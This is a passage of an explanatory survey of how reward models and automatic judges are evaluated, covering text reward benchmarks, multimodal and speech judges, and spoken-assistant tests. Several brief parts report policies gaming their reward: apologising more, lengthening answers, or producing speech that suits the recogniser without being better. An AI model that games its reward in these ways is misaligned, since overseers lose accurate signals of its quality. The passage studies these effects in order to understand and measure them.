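Malik's team then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. The team had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small model trained with supervised fine-tuning, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks in areas such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The team then marked the answers that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the marks for their chosen answers was 0.87.

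That is a strong correlation, though the conditions favoured it. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes any correlation easier to see. The team also chose a weak language model, because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less.

In the second experiment, the team used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train copies of the same Tulu model with 17 different reward models. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

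| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but with poor test scores | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The test identified the worst reward models, but above about 50 a higher score brought no benefit. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only about 55.5. DPO on the same preference data had already reached a policy result of 60.3 without any reward model. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between test score and policy result works out at about −0.7, because the highest scorers happened to come from the other lineage. The top scorer of the 17, at 72.9, also gave the best results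 in best-of-16 sampling, but training with it moved the policy only from 54.1 to 54.5.

The two lineages start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later tuning. Malik and colleagues don't explain why this difference matters so much, and they tested three reward models with one policy, which is too few to show how general the effect is. But the gap remained when they loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and scores from other reward-model tests showed the same pattern. They report each policy at its best point during training, so a run that improved and then collapsed would still look good. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model rather than download the reward model.

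Selection and training make different demands on a reward model. Best-of-16 leaves the language model unchanged. The reward model only has to score a good answer highest among 16, the sizes of the scores are irrelevant, and a mistake on one prompt has no effect on the next. In reinforcement learning, each score changes the model that writes the next batch of answers. If the reward model overrates apologies, the policy apologises more, and its answers drift away from those on which anyone tested the reward model. (Carried far enough, this becomes overoptimisation.)

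Even a reward model that ranks everything correctly can teach slowly. Shang and colleagues analysed a simplified case with one prompt and unrelated outputs. There, training changes an output's logit, the number that determines its probability, at this rate:

rate of change = probability of the output × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model writes a complete delay notice 1% of the time, a passable one with no alternative route 30% of the time, and a bad one otherwise, and the rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the passable notice scores 1.24 above average and the complete notice 1.44 above. The logit of the passable notice grows at a rate of 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.37, while the logit of the complete notice grows at 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014. Training therefore makes the passable notice dominant first and can then stall for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly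 gave the passable notice −1 would avoid this stall.

Some errors that lower test accuracy can therefore help training. Others hardly matter, because they concern outputs that the policy almost never produces or that already score below average. The errors to worry about are high rewards for bad outputs that the policy is reasonably likely to produce. Because the effect of an error depends on the policy, no fixed set of comparisons can give a reward model one score that holds for every use.

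Shang's team also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, chosen to cover a range of RewardBench 2 scores. The correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The team proposed a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse outputs score below the policy's average reward. This usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4. The team used a separate reward model as a proxy for true quality, so the study doesn't directly show what people would have preferred.

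Smaller comparisons had similar results. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models did about equally well in best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly made the policy worse under PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better result on Arena-Hard. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

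A more direct check is to test the reward model on the policy's own answers throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with 25,600 answers per run and an answer key that the reward model had not seen. The reward was an estimated probability that the answer was correct, and it differed from the actual accuracy by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a standard judge. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. Delay notices have no answer key, so the transit company would have to ask passengers to judge samples from several points in training.

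### Attempts at a test that predicts training

Lai and colleagues studied the reasons that generative reward models give. Two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, were almost equally accurate on three tests. On pairs from RewardBench 2, for example, they scored 88.5% and 87.9%. When the team used each one to train Qwen3-8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but Qwen3-8B's benchmark results kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

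The team blames "spurious correctness", in which a reward model makes the right choice for the wrong reason. In its example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic reply over the clinical one, but its explanation cites the chosen reply's bullet points. A policy trained on such choices might learn to write bullet points. To measure the problem, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of replies and check whether the reward model's explanation covered the same decisive points. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices failed this check, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's.

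Plain accuracy on the three tests correlated with the trained policies' results at only 0.22 to 0.38. When the team counted a choice as correct only if the reason for it also passed, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures seem to rest on seven reward models and a single starting policy. Among the six models whose policy averages Lai and colleagues list, plain accuracy correlates at about 0.65 to 0.81 and the stricter score at 0.81 to 0.92. The seventh appears to be RRM-32B, whose run failed, so most of the stricter score's advantage comes from that one run.

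Checking reasons is still sensible, since it distinguished two reward models that accuracy could not. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, graded the others against them, and got the lowest failure rate itself (1.7% on RewardBench 2). A reward model could also give a sound reason that is missing from Gemini's reference reasons.

Another approach is to make the test resemble the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test with 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures and their languages. The prompts concern everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and language such as idioms. For each prompt, strong language models wrote the right answer using an accurate cultural reference, and a wider pool of models wrote three wrong answers using mismatched references. The best reward model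 tested, Qwen3-235B, picked the right answer 76.5% of the time.

Zhang's team used 17 reward models and multilingual prompts to train the same Tulu model as Malik's team. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results on cultural tasks (a correlation of at least 0.77). The figure was below 10% for M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench, which is a general test. CARB scores also correlated strongly with best-of-16 results across 20 reward models. However, the team found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on the cultural content.

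*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. Each of the 2,830 pairs has two competent answers, only one of which meets that user's own criteria. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.94% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. It reached 98–99% when given the criteria, so the pairs have clear right answers. In the main test, though, the reward models are given neither the criteria nor any information about the user. A score above 50% therefore reflects the overlap between personal and general taste, and is weak evidence of skill at personalisation. Adding the user's history to the prompt lowered accuracy.

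Ma and colleagues call the test a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but their evidence is weak. They compared only six reward models, with a policy of half a billion parameters. The rank correlation with the test was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. That was better than two rival tests managed, but with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate of the six came second in both experiments. The raw results are more informative. Best-of-16 improved on the untrained policy with all six reward models, whereas PPO made the policy worse on average with two of them. (The team had switched off the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.)

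| Test | Correlation with best-of-N results | Correlation with results after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 (113 reward models) | None above a score of about 50 (17) |
| Harm-aware accuracy | Not in the main study | Below 0.4 (13 for each of four policies) |
| Accuracy with reasons checked | Not in the main study | 0.92–0.96 (about 7) |
| CARB | Strong (20) | At least 0.77 (17) |
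| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 (6) | 0.37 (6) |

CARB has the best combination of correlation and sample size in the last column, and it is the test closest to the task on which the researchers measured the policy. The transit company would probably learn more from a few hundred comparisons of its own delay notices than from any public ranking of reward models. It would still need a short trial run, because even a well-matched test leaves much of the variation unexplained.

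### Tests for images, sound and video

Reward models for text have the most tests, and new tests keep appearing for increasingly long documents. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists a test that varies where the error occurs in a long answer, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers research reports.

The first Multimodal RewardBench tested reward models on written answers to questions about images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) added tests on the output of models that produce images. It has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs of responses for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing an image, writing an answer that mixes text and images, and reasoning about images. The benchmark presents every pair to each judge in both orders, and guessing scores about 50%.

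| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning about images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% | 51.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. ImageReward, an older scorer trained on people's choices between images, scored only 54.0% on the first task.

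People agreed with each other on more than 90% of the pairs, but the benchmark exaggerates their lead over AI judges because it leaves out many comparisons that are easy for machines and many that are hard for people. For the three tasks that involve making images, the team first discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine AI judges matched. It then discarded pairs on which the human raters disagreed widely or had no clear preference. About half of the rated pairs remained.

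In the same three tasks, judges did worse when both outputs came from the same model. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on text-to-image pairs was 70.4% for images from the same model and 79.7% for images from different models. The lower figure is more relevant to preference tuning, because a reward model in training compares outputs from a single policy. In the reasoning task, every judge favoured answers that contained images. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when only the better answer had an image, but 38.9% of the time when only the worse one did.

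Seven judges' scores on the benchmark correlated at above 0.8 with their results in best-of-8 selection. GPT-4o's accuracy on a visual reasoning test rose from 32% to 45% when GPT-5 chose among its answers. Hu's team did not train any model on scores given by the judges, so the correlation applies only to selection, the use for which RewardBench 2 also predicted results well.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) covers more forms of output with fewer examples. Its test, Omni-RewardBench, has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair comes with a written criterion, so the better response can change with what the user cares about. With ties allowed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among general models, at 66.54%. The paper's own reward model scored 65.36% with ties and 73.68% without. Existing models did especially badly on generated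 audio, 3D objects and edited images.

Synthetic speech has its own tests and is not among the nine tasks. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) uses listeners' quality ratings to form pairs of recordings, then measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the one listeners rated higher. *SDiaReward* (2026) does the same for spoken dialogue.

3D objects and non-speech audio seem to have the thinnest coverage. In Omni-RewardBench, all the generated audio comes from one model, Tango, and all the 3D objects come from another. A reward model that does well on either set may have learned only the typical faults of a single generator. Generated video has slightly better coverage, with clips from up to eight models, but Hu and colleagues left both video and audio to future work.

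## How is synthetic speech judged?

A text-to-speech model can read the transit company's delay notice aloud at the bus stop. The wording is already fixed, so listeners judge only whether the voice pronounces Mill Road correctly, pauses in sensible places and sounds like a person. This is simpler than judging a voice agent that holds a conversation, or comparing two answers with different words, where Broukhim and colleagues found that readers and listeners agreed about as often as they would by chance.

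### Asking listeners

In the most common test, listeners rate one clip at a time from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average is the mean opinion score (MOS). *TTSDS2* (2025) describes two variants. In comparative MOS, listeners hear two clips and mark how much more natural one is than the other. In a speaker-similarity test, used for cloned voices, they judge how alike the voices in two clips are.

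The MUSHRA listening test comes from research on audio compression. As *Macedonian Speech Synthesis for Assistive Technology Applications* (2022) explains, the listener hears a recording labelled as the reference and then rates several versions of it. These include an unlabelled copy of the reference and one or more anchors, which are deliberately muffled copies that help set the low end of the scale.

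| Test | Scale | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOS | 1 to 5 | How good or natural is this clip? | Strong systems bunch together near the top |
| Comparative MOS | −3 to +3 | How much more natural is A than B? | The result depends on the opponent |
| Speaker similarity | 1 to 5 | How alike are these two voices? | A badly read sentence can still sound like the right person |
| MUSHRA | 0 to 100 | How good is each version beside the reference? | Synthetic speech has no agreed anchors |

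Because of the last weakness, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) say in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* that a true MUSHRA test for synthetic speech does not exist. Researchers instead run "MUSHRA-like" tests without anchors, and the scores only show how a clip compares with the others in the same test.

MOS scores are relative too, so a developer can't compare a score of 4.2 with a 4.0 from someone else's paper. Both systems have to be in the same test. One reason is range-equalising bias, mentioned in *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), which is listeners' tendency to spread their marks across the scale whatever the quality of the clips. The same voice might score 4.3 among robotic rivals and 3.6 among excellent ones. Scores also depend on who is listening and how the question is worded. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*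 (2026), Onda, Fukayama and colleagues played the same 100 recordings of Japanese people speaking English to different groups. Native English speakers who rated how natural the clips sounded "as native speech" gave them 2.51 on average, while native Japanese speakers who rated how human-like they sounded gave them 3.65.

Mean opinion scores (MOS) may not separate good systems, even within one test. *Position* (2025) describes a ceiling effect, in which scores level off near the top of the scale as synthetic speech improves. Cooper's team recommends pairwise comparisons and difficult sentences, which reveal finer differences.

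Listeners may also like one speaker more than another. In public listening contests, each system usually speaks in its own voice, so the ranking can partly reflect taste in voices, as *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) points out. That project's reward model avoids the problem by scoring each clip against a human recording of the same sentence by the same speaker. The transit company could do something similar by having both models clone one announcer. It should also equalise the volume, since loudness affects naturalness ratings.

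### Measures that need no listeners

Word error rate compares a speech recogniser's transcript with the script. It adds up the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words in the script (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The company's notice reads "Route 14 is running twenty minutes late because a burst water main has closed Mill Road", which is 16 words. If the recogniser transcribes "Mill" as "Hill", the error rate is 1/16, or 6.25%. For languages such as Chinese and Japanese, developers usually count characters instead of words. The rate can exceed 100% because words or characters the recogniser adds also count as errors. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Raon-OpenTTS*, report 136% for one model on conversational material.

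On easy text, the speech recogniser's error rate has little room left to improve. On Seed-TTS-Eval, a standard test, the error rate is 2.14% for recordings of real people and 1.46% for the synthesiser Qwen3-TTS. Once a synthesiser scores below the human figure, a further drop may only mean that its speech suits the recogniser better. The error rate can also miss mispronounced words, because the recogniser can guess them from context.

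Speaker similarity uses a network trained to tell voices apart. The network turns each clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for clips of the same person. For embeddings a and b, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Scores from different networks aren't comparable, and a large gap in scores may mean little to listeners. In Kim and colleagues' tests, F5-TTS averaged 0.542 and VoxCPM 0.642, but listeners rated their similarity to the original speakers 3.55 and 3.54 out of 5.

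Predicted MOS comes from a neural network trained to estimate listeners' ratings. UTMOS, from the University of Tokyo, is among the most widely used. It gives a clip a single score on the MOS scale and doesn't need a script or a reference recording. Cooper and colleagues object to calling this score "MOS" because it isn't a listener's opinion. They also warn that such predictors may fail on speech that differs from their training data, and that it is hard to predict how much difference will make them fail.

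SpeechLMScore needs no ratings at all. In the method of Maiti, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *SpeechLMScore*, an encoder turns every 20 milliseconds of audio into one of a small set of sound tokens, 50 in the default version. A language model trained on recorded speech then estimates the probability of each token, given the ones before it. The score is the average log-probability over all T tokens:

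SpeechLMScore = (1/T) · Σ log p(dᵢ | d₁, …, dᵢ₋₁)

If a three-token clip has probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.69, −0.92 and −2.30, and the score is their average, −1.30. Scores closer to zero mean the sounds follow one another as they do in ordinary speech. Across 187 systems, most of them built between 2008 and 2020, the score correlated with MOS at about 0.75 when averaged over each system's clips, but at just under 0.5 for single clips. The team found that the score reflects fluency more than pitch. It performed worst on the older synthesisers, where listeners' ratings depended largely on pitch.

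*SpeechBERTScore* (2024) compares synthetic speech with a human recording of the same text. A pretrained speech network converts each short frame of both clips into a list of numbers. For every synthetic frame, a program finds the most similar frame in the recording, and the score is the average of these similarities. The two clips can therefore differ in length. But someone has to make the recording, and a good synthetic reading may score lower just because it differs from it. Because a frame can match any part of the recording, badly placed pauses may also have little effect on the score.

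#### A flat reading that wins on error rate

Suppose one voice reads the delay notice in a monotone, stressing every word equally. The recogniser transcribes all 16 words correctly, so the error rate is 0%. A second voice stresses "twenty minutes" and "Mill Road" and says the small words lightly, as an announcer would. The recogniser misses "has", so the error rate is 6.25%.

The company then plays both clips to 40 passengers. The second voice gets 26 votes, the flat one gets 8, and 6 passengers call it a tie. If a tie counts as half a win, the second voice wins 72.5% of comparisons despite its worse error rate. The missing "has" doesn't matter to passengers, who understood the notice either way.

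Among real systems, too, listeners can prefer the one with the higher error rate. On expressive speech, Qwen3-TTS had an error rate of 5.81%, about twice the 2.77% of Kim's largest model, but listeners rated Qwen3-TTS a quarter of a point higher on comparative MOS.

### Judges trained on listeners' choices

*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often automatic measures pick the clip that listeners find more natural. Over two months, 69 annotators compared 99,000 pairs of clips from six text-to-speech models, in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two. Two annotators judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. The annotators judging a pair all agreed only about half the time, and less often when the speech was expressive. The test used 1,000 pairs with a unanimous winner.

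| Measure | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | 44.5% |
| UTMOS | 53.7% |
| Word error rate | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 69.1% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the annotators' choices | 72.7% |
| SpeechJudge's own judge, trained on the same data | 77.2% |

UTMOS, which is meant to measure naturalness, scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, even though the team had removed every pair on which people disagreed. The results for word error rate and speaker similarity are unsurprising, because neither was meant to measure naturalness.

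The best judge is built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio. It was first trained to imitate written explanations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reinforcement learning then concentrated on pairs that Gemini had judged wrongly, with the annotators' choice as the right answer. Accuracy rose to 79.4% with ten attempts per pair, but would probably be lower on ordinary pairs, where people often disagree. The annotators for English came from a Chinese annotation company and had to pass an English exam, but they did not have to be native speakers, so the judge's standard for natural English may differ somewhat from a native speaker's.

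Collecting those labels would have cost about $70,000 at market rates. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tried to make do with 315 human-labelled comparisons. In their task, which resembles dubbing, a judge hears an English original and two Japanese versions, picks the better one, and compares the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro could label such pairs cheaply, but it labelled only 20% of the comparisons on individual aspects as ties, while people labelled 55% as ties.

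The team used the human labels to find acoustic measurements that predicted listeners' verdicts. To predict verdicts on timing, for example, it used the difference in duration. It converted each measurement into probabilities for A, B and tie, and gave these to Gemini as hints alongside the audio. Gemini then labelled more than 10,000 comparisons for training a smaller judge. The hints brought Gemini's verdicts on the separate qualities closer to people's, but did not detectably improve its overall choices.

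On 290 test comparisons, the best version of the smaller judge matched the majority of three listeners 73.9% of the time. Gemini without hints matched it 71.3% of the time, a difference within the margin of error for a test of this size. A single listener matched the majority 85.8% of the time, but this overstates the human lead because each listener's own vote counts toward the majority. Even when the listeners split 2–1, two of the three match it. The judge matched the majority on 85.9% of unanimous comparisons and 56.9% of split ones, so it should be able to spot a clearly worse dub but is little help in choosing between two close ones.

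Both judges explain their verdicts, which may make them seem more reliable than they are. Huo and colleagues found that listeners preferred one version's longer, more detailed explanations mainly when at least some of its verdicts were wrong.

VoiceJudge is based on about 100,000 human preference pairs, but there is less evidence that it is accurate. Its developers introduced it in *M5-TTS* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small speech model that runs without a graphics processor. VoiceJudge compared 311 pairs of clips from M5-TTS and a rival, MOSS-TTS-Nano. It chose M5-TTS in 84.9% of pairs, and in 86.5% when the order was reversed. It chose the same system both times for 92.6% of pairs.

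That last figure measures only consistency. The report says that internal tests showed "good agreement" with people but gives no number, and it includes no listening test of M5-TTS. The win rate is more credible because M5-TTS was not tuned to score well with VoiceJudge; its training rewards were for speaker similarity, well-placed pauses and correct characters. Still, an 85% win rate is weak evidence that passengers would prefer M5-TTS until someone reports how often VoiceJudge agrees with listeners.

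General-purpose models also need checking. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a commercial synthesiser, compared Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts with those of professional annotators before using the model as a judge. The two agreed 76.2% of the time on whether a sound such as a laugh was present, with a kappa of 0.47. Their ratings correlated at 0.55 for naturalness and 0.42 for expressiveness.

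### Which faults do automatic evaluators notice?

An overall agreement rate doesn't show which faults a measure misses. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) made synthetic speech clips with ten kinds of deliberate fault. These included a wrong sound in a word ("seeb" for "seed"), stress on the wrong syllable, a break in the wrong place ("I dropped my, keys"), and a euphoric voice announcing a dog's death. Three linguists checked every clip, and the final set has 860. The researchers used Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relationship, to measure how well scores from four MOS predictors and four audio language models separated faulty clips from those without faults.

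The MOS predictors detected distorted audio and speech at the wrong speed, but none reliably detected wrong sounds, wrong word stress or misplaced breaks. UTMOSv2, the successor to UTMOS, had a tau of 0.31 for distortions and 0.39 for speed, but 0.00 for wrong sounds and 0.09 for misplaced word stress. One predictor gave higher quality scores to clips in which one speaker's voice faded into another's.

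The language models were better at detecting faults in the words, though their performance depended on the prompt. When asked only about naturalness, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected wrong sounds with the script (0.41) but not without it (−0.09). When the prompt described all ten qualities, it detected wrong sounds even without the script (0.40). Asking for ten separate marks worked badly because several models then gave nearly every clip full marks. No model detected all ten faults under any prompt.

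These faults were deliberate and mostly obvious, so evaluators may do worse on the subtler errors of a finished product. The transit company could take a good UTMOS score as evidence that its audio had little crackle or distortion, but would learn almost nothing about whether the voice had mispronounced a street name.

### Accents and the meaning of "natural"

A MOS predictor can also penalise real human speech that has nothing wrong with it. Onda and colleagues ran UTMOS on recordings of Japanese people speaking English and found that speakers with stronger accents tended to get lower scores. The relationship became stronger after they cleaned up background noise, so noise in the recordings was not the cause.

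To find out whether people do the same, the researchers took recordings of 20 Japanese learners and 4 Americans. They kept each original and made three more versions with software that rebuilds speech with varying success, for 480 clips in all. Half of the 320 listeners were native English speakers and half were native Japanese speakers. Each listener answered one of four questions: how natural the speech sounded, how human-like, how natural as native speech, or how natural as non-native speech.

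Listeners also rated accented speech lower. When asked simply to rate naturalness, native English speakers gave the Americans' cleaned-up recordings 4.28 and the learners' 2.75, a gap of 1.53 points, although all the speakers were human. Asking how human-like the speech sounded narrowed the gap to 1.06. Among Japanese listeners, who hear this accent more often, the same change of wording narrowed it from 0.90 to 0.35.

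The "human-like" question also best separated good rebuilding software from bad, which is the purpose of testing synthesisers. Asking about naturalness "as non-native speech" further weakened the link between accent and rating, but made the software harder to tell apart. The study covers one accent, and its clips were rebuilt from real speech. A text-to-speech model can add faults of its own, which listeners may find hard to distinguish from an accent.

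Some developers use UTMOS as a reward or to filter training data, so the bias could shift a preference-tuned model towards a native accent even if nobody requested one.

### Preference tuning for laughs and sighs

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, tried to make a Mandarin text-to-speech model better at non-verbal sounds. Tags in the script mark where the model should laugh, cough or sigh. An ordinary recogniser doesn't transcribe such sounds, so the team used one that transcribes them as tags. This let them calculate a single error rate that counts both missing laughs and missing syllables as errors.

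No person chose the preference pairs. The model, a version of CosyVoice2, read each training sentence eight times, and a program scored every reading. In the version that listeners later judged, the score combined the error rate with UTMOS:

score = error rate − 0.4 × (UTMOS − 1)/4

Lower scores are better, and one extra point of UTMOS offsets ten percentage points of errors. The team took the reading with the lowest score as the chosen output and the one with the highest score as the rejected output, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The baseline was the same model after an equal number of steps of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same recordings.

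The method was fragile. In a version that used only the error rate, one pass through the data reduced errors on simple test sentences to 2.6%, but a second pass raised them to 31%. Using human recordings as the chosen outputs raised errors to 93%.

On 391 harder sentences with at least two non-verbal sounds each, the tuned model's error rate was 4.25%, against 5.11% for the baseline. The same recogniser had picked the training pairs, though, so some of this gain could come from speech that merely suits the recogniser. Eleven native speakers provided an independent check, with five of them comparing each pair of clips:

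| Question | Tuned model better | Tie | Baseline better | Tuned model's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right non-verbal sounds | 340 | 1,342 | 273 | 55.5% |
| Right words | 186 | 1,630 | 139 | 57.2% |
| More natural non-verbal sounds | 594 | 669 | 584 | 50.4% |
| More natural overall | 674 | 598 | 683 | 49.7% |

The listeners favored the tuned model slightly on accuracy, but they usually heard no difference. Its win rates on the two accuracy questions were only 51.7% and 51.2%, counting ties as half a win. Li's team reports both gains as statistically significant (p = 0.008 and 0.011). But the tests treat all the judgments as independent, when they came from only eleven listeners, with five judgments per pair, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

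The tuned model showed no sign of a gain in naturalness. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for its share would be about 47% to 52%, which is consistent with a small improvement or a small loss.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the clips on a scale of 1 to 5, with the systems' names hidden and their order shuffled. Its naturalness score rose the most, from 2.37 for the baseline to 2.97 for the tuned model, and its score for the accuracy of the non-verbal sounds rose the least, from 3.35 to 3.61. The listeners heard a difference in accuracy but no gain in naturalness. The UTMOS part of the reward doesn't explain Gemini's higher naturalness score, because a version tuned on the error rate alone scored nearly the same (2.92). Li and colleagues conclude that evaluators need better ways to measure small differences in the naturalness of non-verbal sounds.

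## How are spoken assistants judged in conversation?

Suppose the transit company replaces its recorded notice with a telephone assistant. When a caller says wearily, "So the 14's late again," the assistant has to produce both the words and the voice of the reply. It can give the wrong delay, miss the caller's mood, talk over the caller, or pause too long before answering.

Many voice assistants chain together three programs: a speech recogniser, a language model that writes the reply, and a synthesiser that reads it out. The recogniser usually passes on only the words, so the language model gets no sign that the user sounded weary. Speech-to-speech models process and produce sound directly, so they could respond to the user's tone, but they often don't. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) tested how well models adapt to the situation in Chinese, and attributes 43.3% of Gemini Audio's errors to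 overlooking cues in the user's voice.

### Judging the words or the sound

The cheapest way to evaluate a spoken reply is to transcribe it and show the transcript to a text judge. Suppose the assistant says, "I'm so sorry, that must be frustrating. The next bus is twenty minutes away," in a clipped, bored voice. A text judge would probably rate the reply well because the transcript contains an apology, some sympathy and the right time, but the caller hears someone who sounds eager to end the call. The judge couldn't distinguish this recording from a warm reading of the same words.

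A judge that accepts audio may still rely on the words rather than how they are spoken. Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *ParaPairAudioBench*, asked audio models which of two clips better matched a speaking style, such as whispering or sounding confused. When both clips had the same words, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8% of the time, close to the human figure of 86.0%. When the words differed, people still scored 85.3%, but Gemini fell to 36.6%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing among A, B and tie. Such a judge might well rate a curtly spoken reply as warm because its wording is warm. SpeechJudge, which did well at judging naturalness, did no better than guessing across the five qualities in this test.

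A stricter check changes the user's tone and keeps the words fixed. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, synthesised the same sentence in two tones, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a suitable reply to each. Some judges could match the recordings to the replies when given both of each, but often chose the wrong reply when given only one recording, as is normal. These single-sentence items were hard for people too, with seven students scoring between 54% and 72%. The results for longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user became frustrated, are stronger evidence against the judges. Four students scored between 88% and 94% on these, but the judges were especially unreliable.

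### Timing and interruptions

Some newer assistants are "full-duplex", meaning they can listen while they speak. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) describes Full-Duplex-Bench, which plays users' speech to such a model and records whether the model takes its turn. The model should wait if the user pauses mid-sentence, answer once the user has finished, and respond when the user interrupts. A later version of the benchmark also measures how many seconds the model takes to stop talking and to begin a new reply.

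Fixed time limits are a crude standard for judging when a spoken assistant should respond. A caller who trails off after "I need to get to..." may be searching for a street name or may want help. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) therefore scores a response's timing against how people time theirs when the speaker has a similar intention. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with human judgments, compared with 0.46 for fixed rules. On this measure, the best of eleven systems scored 0.47 and people scored 0.86.

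Timing tests define interruptions differently, as *TurnBench* (2026) points out, so their scores are hard to compare. In that paper's results, systems most often mistook other speech for an interruption in casual conversation, where listeners frequently say things like "mm-hm" without wanting a turn.

### Do standard tests predict what users choose?

*Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) compared users' choices with scores on 20 standard tests of speech understanding. The 484 participants, recruited in the United States, spoke requests of their own, read replies to each from two anonymous systems, and chose one or called a tie. They cast 7,500 votes on six systems: five audio models and a chain that joined the speech recogniser Whisper to the language model Llama 3 8B. The chain came first in the votes, although GPT-4o had the best results on the standard tests.

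No test had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.33 with users' preferences. Six systems form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.33 means a test ranked ten pairs in the same order as users did and five in the opposite order. A regression combining the tests explained only 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two tests had a significant positive link with preferences. One was spoken question answering, which a model can do from a transcript. The other was guessing a speaker's age, and that link is doubtful because every system did worse than chance on the test.

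The chain probably won because most requests didn't depend on tone. Half of the 100 requests the researchers listened to were questions about facts. The replies also appeared as text on a screen, so the study tested how well the audio models understood speech and what they wrote, but not how they spoke.

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had people hold ten-minute spoken conversations, each with one of seven models, and collected 776 sets of ratings. The models' average scores on 40 standard tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with overall satisfaction, but leaving out one weak model lowers it to about 0.72. The team also reports a correlation of 0.98 for a regression that predicts satisfaction, but they fitted each regression to six of the models and then scored it on all seven.

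The most common complaint was a robotic style of speech (42.8%), compared with 8.7% for poor speech recognition. But people seem to have cared more about getting something done than about how natural the assistant sounded. Ratings of how well it helped with the task had the strongest correlation with satisfaction (0.78), and ratings of naturalness had the weakest (0.63).

#### Two rankings from live speech

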